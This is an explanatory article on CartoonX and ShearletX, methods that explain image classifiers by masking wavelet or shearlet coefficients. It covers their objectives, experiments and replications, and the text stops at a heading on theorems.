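# CartoonX and ShearletX: Explaining Image Classifiers with Wavelets and Shearlets

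## Explaining a classifier by hiding parts of the image

CartoonX and ShearletX are two methods for explaining the decisions of image classifiers, the neural networks that assign a picture to a class such as "barn" or "frog". Each method searches for a small part of an image that is enough to keep the classifier's decision the same. Earlier methods of this kind hid pixels, while these two hide the coefficients of a transform that describes the image as smooth areas and edges. CartoonX uses wavelets, and ShearletX uses shearlets, which are similar to wavelets but elongated and available in many orientations.

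Both methods come from the mathematician Gitta Kutyniok's group at LMU Munich, with Stefan Kolek as first author. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) introduced CartoonX and was presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2022. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) introduced ShearletX and was presented at CVPR in 2023. Kutyniok had already co-written *Sparse multidimensional representation using shearlets* (Labate, Lim and colleagues, 2005), which introduced shearlets, and the 2019 paper that supplied the optimization framework. In the abstract of her talk *From Mathematical Guarantees to Computational Limits of AI Interpretability* (Kutyniok, 2026), she argues that visually convincing explanations may carry no meaningful information about a model, so we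 need mathematics to settle which properties an explanation should have and whether anyone can compute or verify them.

### Scoring pixels or masking them

Most explanations of image classifiers are saliency maps, pictures that mark which parts of an image mattered for the decision. Pixel attribution methods build the map by giving every pixel a relevance score. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the real one, and Grad-CAM combines the activations of a late network layer with gradients for the chosen class. These methods are fast, but most do not start from a definition of relevance, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the high-scoring pixels mattered. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) cites work in which some attribution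 methods gave the same map regardless of the output they were meant to explain, or even of the network's parameters.

The simplest score, the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, fails even for a linear classifier $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle + b$. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) points out that this gradient is $w$ for every image, so it doesn't show what mattered in a particular image.

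Fong and Vedaldi proposed to start from an experiment instead: delete part of the image and see what happens to the output. A mask $m$ gives each pixel a number between 0 (replace it) and 1 (keep it), and a perturbation $v$, which may be a constant colour, noise or a blurred copy of the image, fills in whatever the mask removes. In the version that leads to CartoonX, which they call the "preservation game", the best mask solves

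$$\max_{m \in [0,1]^n} \; \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\Phi_c(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot v)\big] \;-\; \lambda \|m\|_1 .$$

Here $x$ is the image with its $n$ pixels, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\Phi_c$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the class $c$. The first term is the class probability after masking, averaged over random perturbations, and the optimization favors masks that keep it high. The second term penalizes every pixel kept, since $\|m\|_1$ adds up the mask entries, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting mask keeps a small part of the image that is sufficient evidence for the class.

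Fong and Vedaldi also define a "deletion game", which looks for the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the class probability. This region can differ from the smallest region that is enough to keep the label. In a photograph of two dogs, one dog may be enough to keep the label "dog", but both must be removed to lose it.

### How a mask can draw a false object

A mask with one free entry per pixel can create new patterns as well as select parts of the image. If the perturbation is black, a pixel of brightness 0.9 can take any value from 0 to 0.9, depending on its mask entry, so a bright patch of sky can become almost any grey picture. The objective favours this, because a few thin bright strokes that raise the probability of "barn" incur a much smaller penalty than an entire barn.

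In the ShearletX paper, Kolek and colleagues optimized an unconstrained pixel mask for a photograph that the classifier had correctly labelled "barn". The result showed an artificial barn, made of edges that are not in the photograph. They call such a pattern an explanation artifact, and later built a score to count its false edges. The classifier also labels this image "barn", but the artificial barn doesn't explain why it gave the photograph that label.

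Fong and Vedaldi had encountered the same problem in the deletion game. For a picture of a cup, the optimization added structured swirls along the rim. In another picture, it left a pole in place and added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky. They attributed the problem to training, because networks learn from natural images and can respond in surprising ways to pictures that would almost never occur in normal use. The problem was worse with noise and constant colours than with blur, since they allow sharper contrasts.

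Their remedies all restrict the mask. They shifted it by small random amounts during optimization, penalized differences between neighbouring entries, and computed it on a coarse 28 × 28 grid before enlarging it eightfold. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a comparison of methods that delete parts of the input, calls these tricks key to their method's visually compelling results. This means that some of what looks convincing in the picture comes from the restrictions and not from the classifier.

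By 2019 Fong and Vedaldi had a complaint of their own. Fong and colleagues objected that class score, mask size and smoothness have no common unit, so that different weights produce different masks and nobody can say how to compare them. They therefore fixed the area of the mask, say at 10% of the image, and maximized the class score alone, with blur as the perturbation. To keep the mask smooth they built it from a coarser auxiliary mask $\bar m$ and a soft-edged disc $k$:

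$$m(u) = \max_{w}\, k(u-w)\,\bar m(w).$$

Each entry of $\bar m$ places a disc on the image, and where discs overlap, the mask takes the larger value. The mask cannot change faster from one pixel to the next than the edge of the disc does. This proven bound rules out thin strokes. Kolek and colleagues call the result a smooth pixel mask.

The ShearletX paper starts from a drawback of this bound. A mask that needs several pixels to fall from 1 to 0 cannot keep the bars of a cage and remove the bird behind them. When relevant detail lies on top of or right beside irrelevant detail, a smooth mask keeps both, so the viewer learns roughly where the evidence for the classification is but not what it is.

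### Rate-distortion explanations

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, with Kutyniok among the authors, put the same idea into the language of data compression. A compressed file has a rate (how much one stores) and a distortion (how far the restored file is from the original). In a rate-distortion explanation, or RDE, the rate is the number of input components kept. The distortion is how far the classifier's output moves when random values replace the rest:

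$$D(m) = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[d\big(\Phi(x),\, \Phi(m\odot x + (1-m)\odot v)\big)\Big],$$

where $d$ measures the gap between two outputs, for instance by the squared difference. This is not quite Fong and Vedaldi's criterion. Their objective rewards a masked image for scoring higher than the original, whereas a squared difference penalizes a rise as much as a fall. The difference is real: for a photograph of a porcupine, Fong and colleagues found that about 15% of the image, kept on its own, scored higher than the full picture.

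Macdonald and colleagues asked for the smallest set of components that keeps the distortion below a limit. The CartoonX paper turns this round and fixes a budget of $\ell$ components:

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^n} D(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m\|_0 \le \ell,$$

where $\|m\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries. The two forms describe the same trade-off, as *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) notes in its own treatment of the framework.

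Solving this problem exactly is probably infeasible. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 components and $2^{65{,}536}$ possible 0/1 masks, and evaluating even one mask requires averaging over all the ways of filling in the hidden part. Macdonald and colleagues proved a hardness result for binary inputs and Boolean circuits that neural networks of moderate size can represent. They showed that deciding whether some set of at most $k$ components preserves the output with a given probability (at least one half, but less than one) is $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$-complete. Computer scientists believe this class is much harder than NP.

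Even approximating the smallest set is hard. Keeping all $n$ components gives a set at most $n$ times larger than the smallest one. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of $n^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so none can guarantee a result much better than keeping everything. These are worst-case results, and the problem may be easier for a particular trained classifier, but they justify using heuristics.

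The heuristic is to let the mask entries take any value between 0 and 1 and to replace the budget by a price:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} D(m) + \lambda \|m\|_1 .$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser mask, with fewer nonzero entries. Small changes to the mask now produce small changes in the objective, so we can use gradient descent and estimate the expectation by averaging over random samples. However, this no longer guarantees finding the smallest sufficient set. The problem is not convex, so the search may stop at a good mask that is not the best one, and an entry of 0.4 mixes the original value with the perturbation instead of fully keeping or removing it.

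A second difficulty is that an image half replaced by noise may look like nothing in the training data, as Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020) observed in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*. Training may never have shaped how the classifier responds to such images, and in that case a low distortion is little evidence about its decision on the original image. They trained a second network to fill the gaps with plausible content.

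### Why the choice of components matters

Heiß and colleagues also applied the framework to audio. They split recorded notes into magnitude (how strong each frequency is) and phase (how the frequencies line up in time) to test which of the two an instrument classifier relied on. A mask over individual sound samples could not have shown this. For guitars, the optimized mask kept phase (weight 0.999) and dropped magnitude (weight 0). For strings, it did the reverse.

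In general, the input is $x = f(h)$, where $h$ lists its components in some representation and $f$ turns them back into the input. The mask $m$ and the perturbation $v$ act on $h$, and the classifier receives $f(m \odot h + (1-m)\odot v)$.

Kolek and colleagues show why the representation matters with a toy classifier on the plane that depends only on a point's angle, not its distance from the origin. For example, the class might be "yes" when the angle is between 30° and 60°, and the input might be the point (0.6, 0.6), at 45°. In Cartesian coordinates, if we keep the first coordinate and draw the second at random between −1 and 1, only about one draw in three gives a "yes". The result is the same if we keep the second coordinate instead. In polar coordinates, if we keep the angle and draw the distance at random, every draw gives a "yes". One component therefore explains the decision completely,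 but only in a representation that has angle as a component.

In the same example, the gradient misses the importance of the angle. Near 45°, a small turn doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero in every direction, which suggests that nothing matters. Only large random changes to the angle show that the decision depends on it.

### Wavelets and cartoon-like images

CartoonX uses an image's wavelet coefficients as its components. Each coefficient measures how strongly the image changes at one place, scale and orientation. The coefficients of Haar wavelets, the oldest and simplest kind, can be computed using only sums and differences.

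Take a row of four pixels, (8, 8, 2, 2). Replace each neighbouring pair by its sum and its difference, both divided by $\sqrt{2}$. The sums are $16/\sqrt2$ and $4/\sqrt2$, and both differences are 0, since neither pair contains a change. Now do the same to the two sums, which gives

$$\frac{16/\sqrt2 + 4/\sqrt2}{\sqrt2} = 10, \qquad \frac{16/\sqrt2 - 4/\sqrt2}{\sqrt2} = 6 .$$

The transform has turned four nonzero pixels into two nonzero coefficients. The 10 encodes the overall brightness, and the 6 encodes the step in the middle. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ makes the transform orthonormal, so it preserves the sum of squares: $64+64+4+4 = 136 = 100+36$.

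Setting the coefficient 6 to zero turns the row (8, 8, 2, 2) into (5, 5, 5, 5), which has the same average but no edge. Setting the first pixel to zero instead gives (0, 8, 2, 2), which has a new edge between the first two pixels. Kolek and colleagues later proved a version of this difference for idealized continuous images.

In two dimensions, the Haar transform works on blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. Each block gives one scaled sum and three differences: left against right, top against bottom, and one diagonal pair against the other. These differences are the finest coefficients, in three orientations. The sums form an image of half the width and half the height, and the transform repeats the same step on that image. After five rounds, a 256 × 256 image is reduced to 8 × 8 sums, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, plus the differences from every round. The total number of coefficients is still 65,536.

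This description needs very few nonzero numbers for a flat wall or a clear sky, because the differences there are close to zero. Edges need more, since a vertical edge over the full height of the image crosses 128 blocks at the finest scale, 64 at the next, and 248 in total over all five scales.

In mathematics, a cartoon-like image consists of smooth areas separated by edges along smooth curves. Kutyniok's survey *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the standard definition, $f = f_0 + f_1 \cdot \chi_B$, where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are smooth (twice continuously differentiable) and $\chi_B$ equals 1 inside a region $B$ with a smoothly curved boundary and 0 outside it. The image equals $f_0$ outside $B$ and $f_0 + f_1$ inside it, so any jump lies along the boundary. *Dualizable Shearlet Frames and Sparse Approximation* (2014) justifies the model on the grounds that edges are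 prominent in images and that neurons in the human visual cortex respond strongly to them.

CartoonX relies on the fact that wavelets encode cartoon-like images far more sparsely than pixels do. If an explanation may keep only a few wavelet coefficients, it will tend to show smooth areas with some edges, without a separate rule that forces the mask to be smooth. Textures such as fur, grass and gravel change from pixel to pixel, so explaining a classifier that relies on them takes many fine coefficients. Wavelets also need many coefficients to follow an edge along a curve, as Guo, Kutyniok and Labate (2005) note in *Sparse Multidimensional Representations*, a weakness that shearlets address.

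## CartoonX: keeping the wavelet coefficients that matter

CartoonX is a rate-distortion explanation method that finds a mask over an image's wavelet coefficients. It then converts the masked coefficients back into a picture, which is the explanation.

### The algorithm

Kolek and colleagues first compute the wavelet transform of each colour channel. Every combination of place, scale and orientation then has three coefficients (red, green and blue), and a single mask entry controls all three. For an image of 256 × 256 pixels, the mask has roughly 65,000 entries. They all start at 1, so at first the mask keeps the whole image and the distortion is zero. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

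1. Draw $L$ sets of random coefficients $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(L)}$ from a normal distribution. Its mean and standard deviation match those of the image's own coefficients, separately for each scale.
2. Mix the random coefficients with the image's coefficients $h$ and apply the inverse transform $f$. This gives $L$ partly noisy images, $y^{(i)} = f(m \odot h + (1-m)\odot v^{(i)})$, whose pixel values the algorithm clips to the range from 0 to 1.
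3. Run the classifier on these images and average the distortion.
4. Add $\lambda$ times the size of the mask, which gives the loss

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} d\big(\Phi(x), \Phi(y^{(i)})\big)^2 + \lambda \|m\|_1 .$$

5. Change the mask by one gradient step that lowers the loss, and clip its entries to the range from 0 to 1.

The noise has to match each scale because coarse coefficients are usually much larger than fine ones. A single noise level would be far too strong for the fine coefficients or far too weak for the coarse ones.

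After the last step, the algorithm multiplies the mask by the wavelet coefficients of a greyscale copy of the image, inverts the transform and clips the result. The final picture contains no noise because the mask only reduces the removed coefficients towards zero.

The experiments use the Daubechies 3 wavelet, a smoother relative of the Haar wavelet, with five scales. Each explanation takes 2,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001. With 64 noise samples per step, the classifier processes 128,000 noisy images to explain one photograph. Kolek and colleagues explain two networks trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs: MobileNetV3-Small, which gets about 68% of the labels right, and VGG16, which gets about 72%. The most similar method they compare against is Pixel RDE, which uses the same framework but masks pixels instead of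 wavelet coefficients.

### The parallel with image compression

Wavelet-based image compression also keeps a few coefficients and discards the rest. If the transform is orthonormal, the squared error in the restored image equals the sum of the squares of the discarded coefficients, so keeping the coefficients that are largest in magnitude minimizes the error. If we could keep only one coefficient for the row (8, 8, 2, 2) in the Haar example, we would keep the 10, and dropping the 6 would give a squared error of 36.

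CartoonX measures the error in the classifier's output instead. A large coefficient that describes the brightness of a wall may not affect the output, while a small one on the edge of a beak may affect it a great deal. The algorithm therefore can't choose coefficients by size and has to search for the ones to keep. It also replaces the discarded coefficients with noise, whereas compression sets them to zero.

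### How to read the picture

CartoonX penalizes every coefficient it keeps equally, but some coefficients cover far more of the image than others. With Haar wavelets and five scales, one coefficient sets the average brightness of a 32 × 32 pixel block, while reproducing that block in full detail takes 1,024 coefficients. Keeping a blurred version of a region therefore adds a much smaller penalty than keeping its detail, so if sharp detail survives the optimization, it is probably because removing it would have raised the distortion.

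In the version published at ECCV, Kolek and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a sports car, an SUV and some dogs, which the classifier labels "sports car". The explanation keeps the sports car sharp and blurs the SUV and the dogs. For another photograph, labelled "basketball", the explanation keeps the player and the basket sharp and blurs the crowd. Kolek and colleagues conclude that the SUV, the dogs and the crowd were irrelevant to these labels.

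They also insist that the picture is meant as an image that is sufficient for the decision, not as a heatmap. A bright patch is therefore usually a bright part of the photograph that the mask kept, and its brightness doesn't measure its importance. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, a book chapter by the same five authors, add that a black region in the explanation may still have mattered if it was already black in the photograph.

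The 2021 version of the CartoonX paper says that blurred objects are not relevant to the classifier, but the chapter says that a bright blurred region is relevant at low resolution. The chapter's reading fits the objective better, because the penalty favours dropping any coefficient that makes no difference, even one that covers a large area. But a viewer can't tell from the picture whether the classifier needed the region's general brightness or the optimization just failed to remove it. The ShearletX paper later treats these areas as a flaw and adds a penalty against them.

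During the optimization, the classifier receives colour images with noise in place of the removed coefficients, and the low distortion is measured on these images. The reader sees a greyscale picture without the noise, and no step in the algorithm checks that the classifier gives this picture the same label.

### Misclassified images and failures

Kolek and colleagues see explaining mistakes as the main practical use of CartoonX, and they show several made by MobileNetV3-Small. In one example, the network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper". In the CartoonX explanation, the man seems to be holding a baby. The authors suggest that the network associates diapers with babies, and babies with the way the man is holding the dog.

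In another photograph, the classifier labels a dog on a leopard-print chair as "Egyptian cat", a breed that can have similar markings. CartoonX joins the dog's head to parts of the chair, which form the torso and legs of a cat. The classifier labels a man in a striped sweater, seen from behind, as "screw", and the explanation keeps the stripes, which resemble a screw's thread.

These accounts are interpretations of pictures, and the paper contains no separate tests of them. The optimization shows only that the kept coefficients hold the output near its original value under one kind of noise, not that the network associates a pose with babies. To test that, one could photograph people holding other objects in the same pose and see whether the probability of "diaper" rises. For the cat, one could cover the chair in plain fabric. Viewers also know the label before they look at the explanation,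 and a blurred dog in someone's arms looks more like a baby to a person who has just read "diaper". The paper's wording became slightly more cautious, changing from "revealing" the association with babies in 2021 to "possibly revealing" it in the published version.

The choice of components can also change the explanation for the same image and classifier. In the chapter's example of a correctly labelled snail, Pixel RDE marks the inner shell and part of the head, while CartoonX keeps the shell without the head. The chapter interprets this as showing that the shell is enough. Both explanations could be right, because an image may contain several parts that are each sufficient. But then neither identifies the one part that the decision depended on.

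The authors also show pictures that they could not interpret, with the labels "vulture", "cliff", "bustard" and "goldfinch". They note that other methods mostly did no better on these images, and that the network may have made its decisions for reasons people cannot interpret. This is possible, but it makes failures hard to learn from, because a poor explanation of a sensible classifier can look the same as a faithful explanation of a strange one.

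### The quantitative test

To compare CartoonX with pixel-based methods, Kolek and colleagues used each method to rank the components of 100 random ImageNet images by relevance within each image. The components are wavelet coefficients for CartoonX and pixels for the other methods. They kept the most relevant components, replaced the rest with noise, and measured the distortion, which is how much the classifier's probabilities changed. With a good explanation, distortion should fall quickly as more components are kept, and early on it fell fastest with CartoonX.

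They also ran the test in reverse, replacing the most relevant components first. A good explanation should make the distortion rise quickly in this case, and CartoonX had the sharpest early rise. Across a range of $\lambda$ values, CartoonX consistently reached lower distortion with sparser masks than Pixel RDE.

Besides Pixel RDE, the experiments in the paper include the following methods:

- Integrated Gradients.
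- SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.
- Guided Backprop and LRP, which pass signals back through the network's layers by special rules.
- LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image.
- Grad-CAM and a variant called Guided Grad-CAM, both added in the published version.

The ShearletX paper later pointed out a missing competitor, the smooth pixel mask, which also produces smooth areas.

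The ranking may not be fair, because a given percentage of wavelet coefficients can hold more of the picture than the same percentage of pixels. In a Haar transform of a 256 × 256 image, 4,096 coefficients, about 6% of the total, describe everything except the two finest scales. Keeping them preserves the whole scene at a quarter of its width and height, whereas keeping 6% of the pixels leaves one pixel in sixteen and replaces the rest with noise.

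Kolek and colleagues reply that choosing wavelet coefficients at random is not inherently more efficient than choosing pixels at random. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that any set of wavelet coefficients would beat a set of pixels. But three quarters of Haar coefficients belong to the finest scale, so a random choice picks mostly fine detail and misses most of the coarse coefficients that make wavelets efficient. A harder baseline would keep the coarsest coefficients first, or the largest, as compression does, without using the classifier. Comparing CartoonX with this baseline would show how much the search contributes. In the chapter, Kolek and colleagues say they expected an advantage over Pixel RDE because the wavelet transform already encodes natural images sparsely.

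All the tests also draw their noise from the distribution that CartoonX used during its optimization. CartoonX searches directly for masks with low distortion under this noise, while Integrated Gradients and the other attribution methods do not, so part of its lead over them comes from the choice of test. The comparison with Pixel RDE is fairer in this respect because Pixel RDE also minimizes distortion under Gaussian noise, but it still compares wavelet coefficients with pixels.

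The authors checked by eye how much the explanations depend on the settings:

- **Penalty.** CartoonX reacted less to changes in $\lambda$ than Pixel RDE did, which makes a suitable value easier to find. With $\lambda = 0$ nothing pushes the mask away from 1, and the explanation is the greyscale photograph.
- **Wavelet.** Different wavelets gave consistent pictures, except for Haar, which produced large square blocks. The authors advise against using it.
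- **Distortion.** Four ways of measuring it made no significant difference. One of them rewarded a high probability for the predicted class, much as Fong and Vedaldi's objective does, so in these examples it hardly mattered whether the objective penalized a rise in the score.
- **Perturbation.** Noise gave much more meaningful explanations than replacing the removed coefficients with zeros.

So the perturbation matters far more than the distortion measure, and the group's own texts give conflicting advice about it.

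### Noise or inpainting

In the chapter, Kolek and colleagues worry, as Heiß and colleagues do, that unnatural inputs can corrupt an explanation. They say that perturbing an input with constants, noise or blur makes it less like natural data. The exception is filling the gaps with an inpainting network, like the one Heiß and colleagues trained. The chapter uses an inpainting network in its audio experiments but noise in its image experiments.

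The CartoonX paper gives a reason to avoid inpainting. Suppose a classifier labels a street scene "car" because of the car, and the mask keeps only a traffic light. If the inpainting network has learned that cars usually appear near traffic lights, it draws a car into the gap every time. The classifier still outputs "car", so the distortion stays low, and the explanation shows the traffic light but omits the car. A viewer can't tell whether the car was irrelevant or just easy for the inpainting network to predict. Kolek and colleagues repeat this argument in the ShearletX paper, where they again choose noise.

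The disagreement is about which error is worse. With inpainting, the explanation describes both the classifier and the inpainting network, and it can omit evidence that the classifier used. Noise avoids the second network, but it produces inputs that the classifier would never normally receive, and some of the kept detail may only be there to counteract the noise. Kolek and colleagues prefer noise because its distribution is simple and well understood, and they accept that it represents the data poorly. This is reasonable for a method meant to expose a classifier's mistakes, since a biased inpainting network could hide them. But the chapter's warning still applies. Running both kinds of perturbation on the same images would show how often the explanation changes, and the CartoonX paper lists the effect of inpainting as future work.

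### Runtime and the need for gradients

CartoonX is slow. The 2021 version of the paper reports 81.56 seconds for one image with MobileNetV3-Small on an NVIDIA Titan RTX graphics card, compared with 70.53 seconds for Pixel RDE and 0.48 seconds for Integrated Gradients. A later version reports 45.10 seconds for CartoonX, but with 16 noise samples per step instead of 64. That is still about 94 times as long as Integrated Gradients takes. Most of the time goes to running the classifier thousands of times, and the wavelet transform adds comparatively little.

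Kolek and colleagues call CartoonX "model-agnostic", a term that often describes methods that need only a model's outputs. CartoonX doesn't depend on a particular network architecture, but it does need gradients. The researchers acknowledge that this limits it to differentiable models, which excludes decision trees. It also can't explain a classifier available only through an interface that returns labels or scores.

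The chapter describes a gradient-free alternative that starts from an empty mask and repeatedly adds the component that lowers the distortion most. For an image with 65,536 coefficients and 64 noise samples, choosing the first component alone would take about 4.2 million classifier runs. The chapter recommends this approach only for inputs with few components or for very sparse masks.

### Two replications

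Two teams published replications of CartoonX in *ReScience C*, a journal for computational replications, in July 2023. In *Reproducibility Study of "CartoonX"*, Taslimi, Foeng and colleagues (2023) checked the claims that the method extracts visual explanations, that these show piecewise smooth regions rather than the scattered pixels of earlier methods, and that it reaches lower distortion.

In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of CartoonX*, Dubbeldam, Eijpe and colleagues (2023) tested similar claims and found support for them. Using the original code, they obtained piecewise smooth explanations and judged that most gave valuable insights. They also reproduced most of the distortion experiments, and CartoonX still had the lower distortion where their results didn't match exactly. This makes an error in the original measurements less likely, but repeating the experiments doesn't remove the advantage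 that wavelets and the choice of noise may give CartoonX.

The distortion experiments took more work because they had no public code, so Dubbeldam and colleagues wrote their own. The original repository, *CartoonX* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), contains the method and a notebook for explaining example images. Dubbeldam and colleagues also found some settings unclear in both the paper and the code, and Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues answered most of their questions.

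The group's chapter shows how easily such gaps arise. It multiplies the distortion by 100 and sets $\lambda = 3$ for CartoonX. Under the formula as written, each fully kept coefficient adds 3 to the objective and losing the class entirely adds at most 100, so the best mask could keep at most the equivalent of 33 coefficients. The implementation presumably averages the penalty over all the mask entries, but the formula doesn't include this step.

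Dubbeldam and colleagues tested the claim that CartoonX is model-agnostic by applying it to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The original experiments had used only convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The explanations for the vision transformer were almost as good as those for a convolutional network. This is evidence that CartoonX works across architectures, but it still requires gradients, which a vision transformer also supplies.

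The team also tried to shorten the runtime by using simple heuristics to start the optimization from a better mask than all ones, but these brought no improvement. All their experiments together took about 38.4 hours on a single Titan RTX, the same graphics card model the original authors used.

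## ShearletX: keeping the edges that matter

Kolek and colleagues designed ShearletX to fix two weaknesses in their earlier work on CartoonX. CartoonX explanations contain blurry areas that are hard to interpret, and the researchers had not compared the method with the smooth pixel mask. ShearletX replaces wavelets with shearlets, which describe edges with fewer coefficients, and adds a penalty that removes the blur.

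### How shearlets describe edges

A wavelet coefficient measures change within a roughly square patch of the image. A shearlet coefficient measures it within a long, thin patch that can lie in many directions. All these probes come from a single function $\psi$, the mother shearlet:

$$\psi_{a,s,t}(u) = a^{-3/4}\,\psi\big(A_a^{-1}S_s^{-1}(u-t)\big), \qquad A_a=\begin{pmatrix} a&0\\0&\sqrt a\end{pmatrix},\quad S_s=\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

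Here $u$ is a point in the plane. The matrix $A_a$ multiplies the probe's width by $a$ and its length by $\sqrt a$. At $a = 1/256$, the width shrinks to 1/256 and the length only to 1/16, so the probe becomes 16 times as long as it is wide. The matrix $S_s$ tilts the probe by sliding each horizontal row sideways in proportion to its height, and $t$ then shifts the probe into place. A second family with the two axes swapped covers edges that are close to horizontal. Each coefficient is the sum of the image multiplied point by point by the probe.

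Curvelets, an earlier system with the same proportions, rotate their probes instead of shearing them. Kutyniok and Labate, in *Resolution of the Wavefront Set using Continuous Shearlets*, point out that curvelets need infinitely many generating functions, whereas shearlets need one. Shearing by a whole number also maps the pixel grid onto itself, unlike most rotations.

The square root in $A_a$ matches the geometry of smooth curves, which deviate from a tangent by an amount that grows with the square of the distance from the point where it touches the curve. A piece of edge 1/16 long therefore deviates from a straight line by about 1/256, up to a constant that depends on the curvature, so it fits inside a probe with these proportions.

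*On the sample complexity of Fourier compressed sensing* (Alberti, Felisi and Güleken, 2026) gives the resulting counts. At scale $j$, where wavelets and shearlets are about $2^{-j}$ wide, an edge crosses about $2^j$ wavelets, all of which can have sizeable coefficients. Only the shearlets that lie along the edge matter, and there are about $2^{j/2}$ of them. A shearlet that crosses the edge at an angle contributes little because its positive and negative parts nearly cancel. At $j = 8$, this gives 16 shearlet coefficients and 256 wavelet coefficients, up to constants.

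Because of this, when we keep the $N$ largest coefficients of a cartoon-like image, the squared error falls like $1/N$ for wavelets and like $(\log N)^3/N^2$ for shearlets. Alberti and colleagues confirmed the advantage on 256 × 256 images of separate discs, where shearlets needed far fewer coefficients for the same accuracy.

However, a sparser description doesn't guarantee an equal gain in every task. When Alberti and colleagues reconstructed the disc images from incomplete frequency measurements, shearlets reduced the number of measurements needed by only about a factor of two. Experiments are also needed to determine whether shearlets improve explanations.

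Shearlets are sparse only in the sense that few of their coefficients are large. They produce many more coefficients than wavelets do because they overlap heavily. The system in ShearletX produces 49 coefficients for every pixel value, so the mask for a 256 × 256 image has about 3.2 million entries, compared with about 65,000 for wavelets.

### The objective

Let $h$ be the shearlet coefficients of the image, $f$ the inverse transform and $v$ random noise. ShearletX looks for the mask that solves

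$$\max_{m\in[0,1]^n}\;\mathbb{E}_v\big[\Phi_c\big(f(m\odot h+(1-m)\odot v)\big)\big]-\lambda_1\|m\|_1-\lambda_2\|f(m\odot h)\|_1 .$$

The first term, from Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, is the average class probability after noise replaces the masked-out coefficients. The second term penalizes every coefficient kept, as in CartoonX.

The third term is new. It penalizes the brightness left in the explanation, $f(m \odot h)$, because the norm adds up the absolute values of the image's pixels.

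A flat piece of wall shows why this removes blur. Suppose the wall covers 32 × 32 pixels and has brightness 0.5. With five scales of Haar wavelets, a single coefficient is enough to keep it, so keeping it adds only 1 to the sum in the second term but 1,024 × 0.5 = 512 to the sum in the third. CartoonX doesn't have the third term, so it can keep the wall with little penalty.

Kolek and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 2$. As with CartoonX, the implementation presumably averages the penalties instead of summing them.

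Kolek and colleagues write that ShearletX keeps a smooth area only if it is important for the classifier, and that it may distort a colour that isn't. In their examples, ShearletX keeps the brown of an English foxhound's head and the green of a frog. The objective supports the slightly weaker claim that, at the best mask, an area is kept if removing it would lower the class probability by more than it would lower the penalties. The reduction in penalties depends on brightness. A white dog adds a lot to the third term, while a black dog adds almost nothing, so the white dog has to matter more to the classifier to be kept.

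### What each change contributes

WaveletX uses the same objective as ShearletX but with wavelets in place of shearlets, so the effects of the brightness penalty and the transform can be examined separately. WaveletX adds the penalty to CartoonX, and in the published examples the blurry areas disappear. ShearletX then replaces the wavelets with shearlets, and the edges become crisper. This second comparison doesn't completely isolate the transform, because WaveletX also uses a different $\lambda_2$, set to 10.

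The CartoonX pictures in this comparison are also new. Kolek and colleagues made them by running WaveletX with $\lambda_2 = 0$, using 300 optimization steps and a learning rate of 0.1 instead of the original 2,000 steps and rate of 0.001. The noise is uniform instead of normal, and it is weaker because values spread evenly within one standard deviation of the mean have only about 58% of the original standard deviation. Using the same settings for both methods isolates the effect of the penalty, but the pictures don't show how blurry CartoonX is with its published settings.

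ShearletX avoids false patterns without requiring its masks to be smooth. Each mask entry can take any value regardless of its neighbours' values, and the penalties favour keeping few coefficients and little brightness. ShearletX can therefore keep the bars of a cage and remove the bird behind them, which a smooth pixel mask can't do. But smoothness also stops pixel masks from creating false objects, so ShearletX needs another way to prevent them.

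### Why masking should not create edges

Kolek and colleagues argue that the transform itself provides this protection. A smooth part of an image looks flatter as we zoom in, so its coefficients shrink quickly at finer scales. The jump at an edge stays the same height, so the coefficients there shrink slowly. A mask multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1. It can make coefficients smaller, but it can't turn fast decay into slow decay, so it can't create an edge.

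Applying the pixel mask (1, 0, 1, 0) to a row of four equal pixels, (8, 8, 8, 8), gives (8, 0, 8, 0), which has three false edges. The Haar coefficients of the original row are 16 for the overall brightness and 0 for all three differences. A mask on these coefficients can lower the 16 and darken the row, but it can't add edges because the zeros stay zero.

Kutyniok and Labate calculated how shearlet coefficients decay for a white disc on a black background. When a shearlet lies along the disc's boundary, its coefficient shrinks like $a^{3/4}$, so going from $a = 1/16$ to $a = 1/256$ makes it only 8 times smaller. Away from the boundary, coefficients eventually shrink faster than any power of $a$. For comparison, a decay like $a^4$ would make them 65,536 times smaller over the same range.

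### The two theorems

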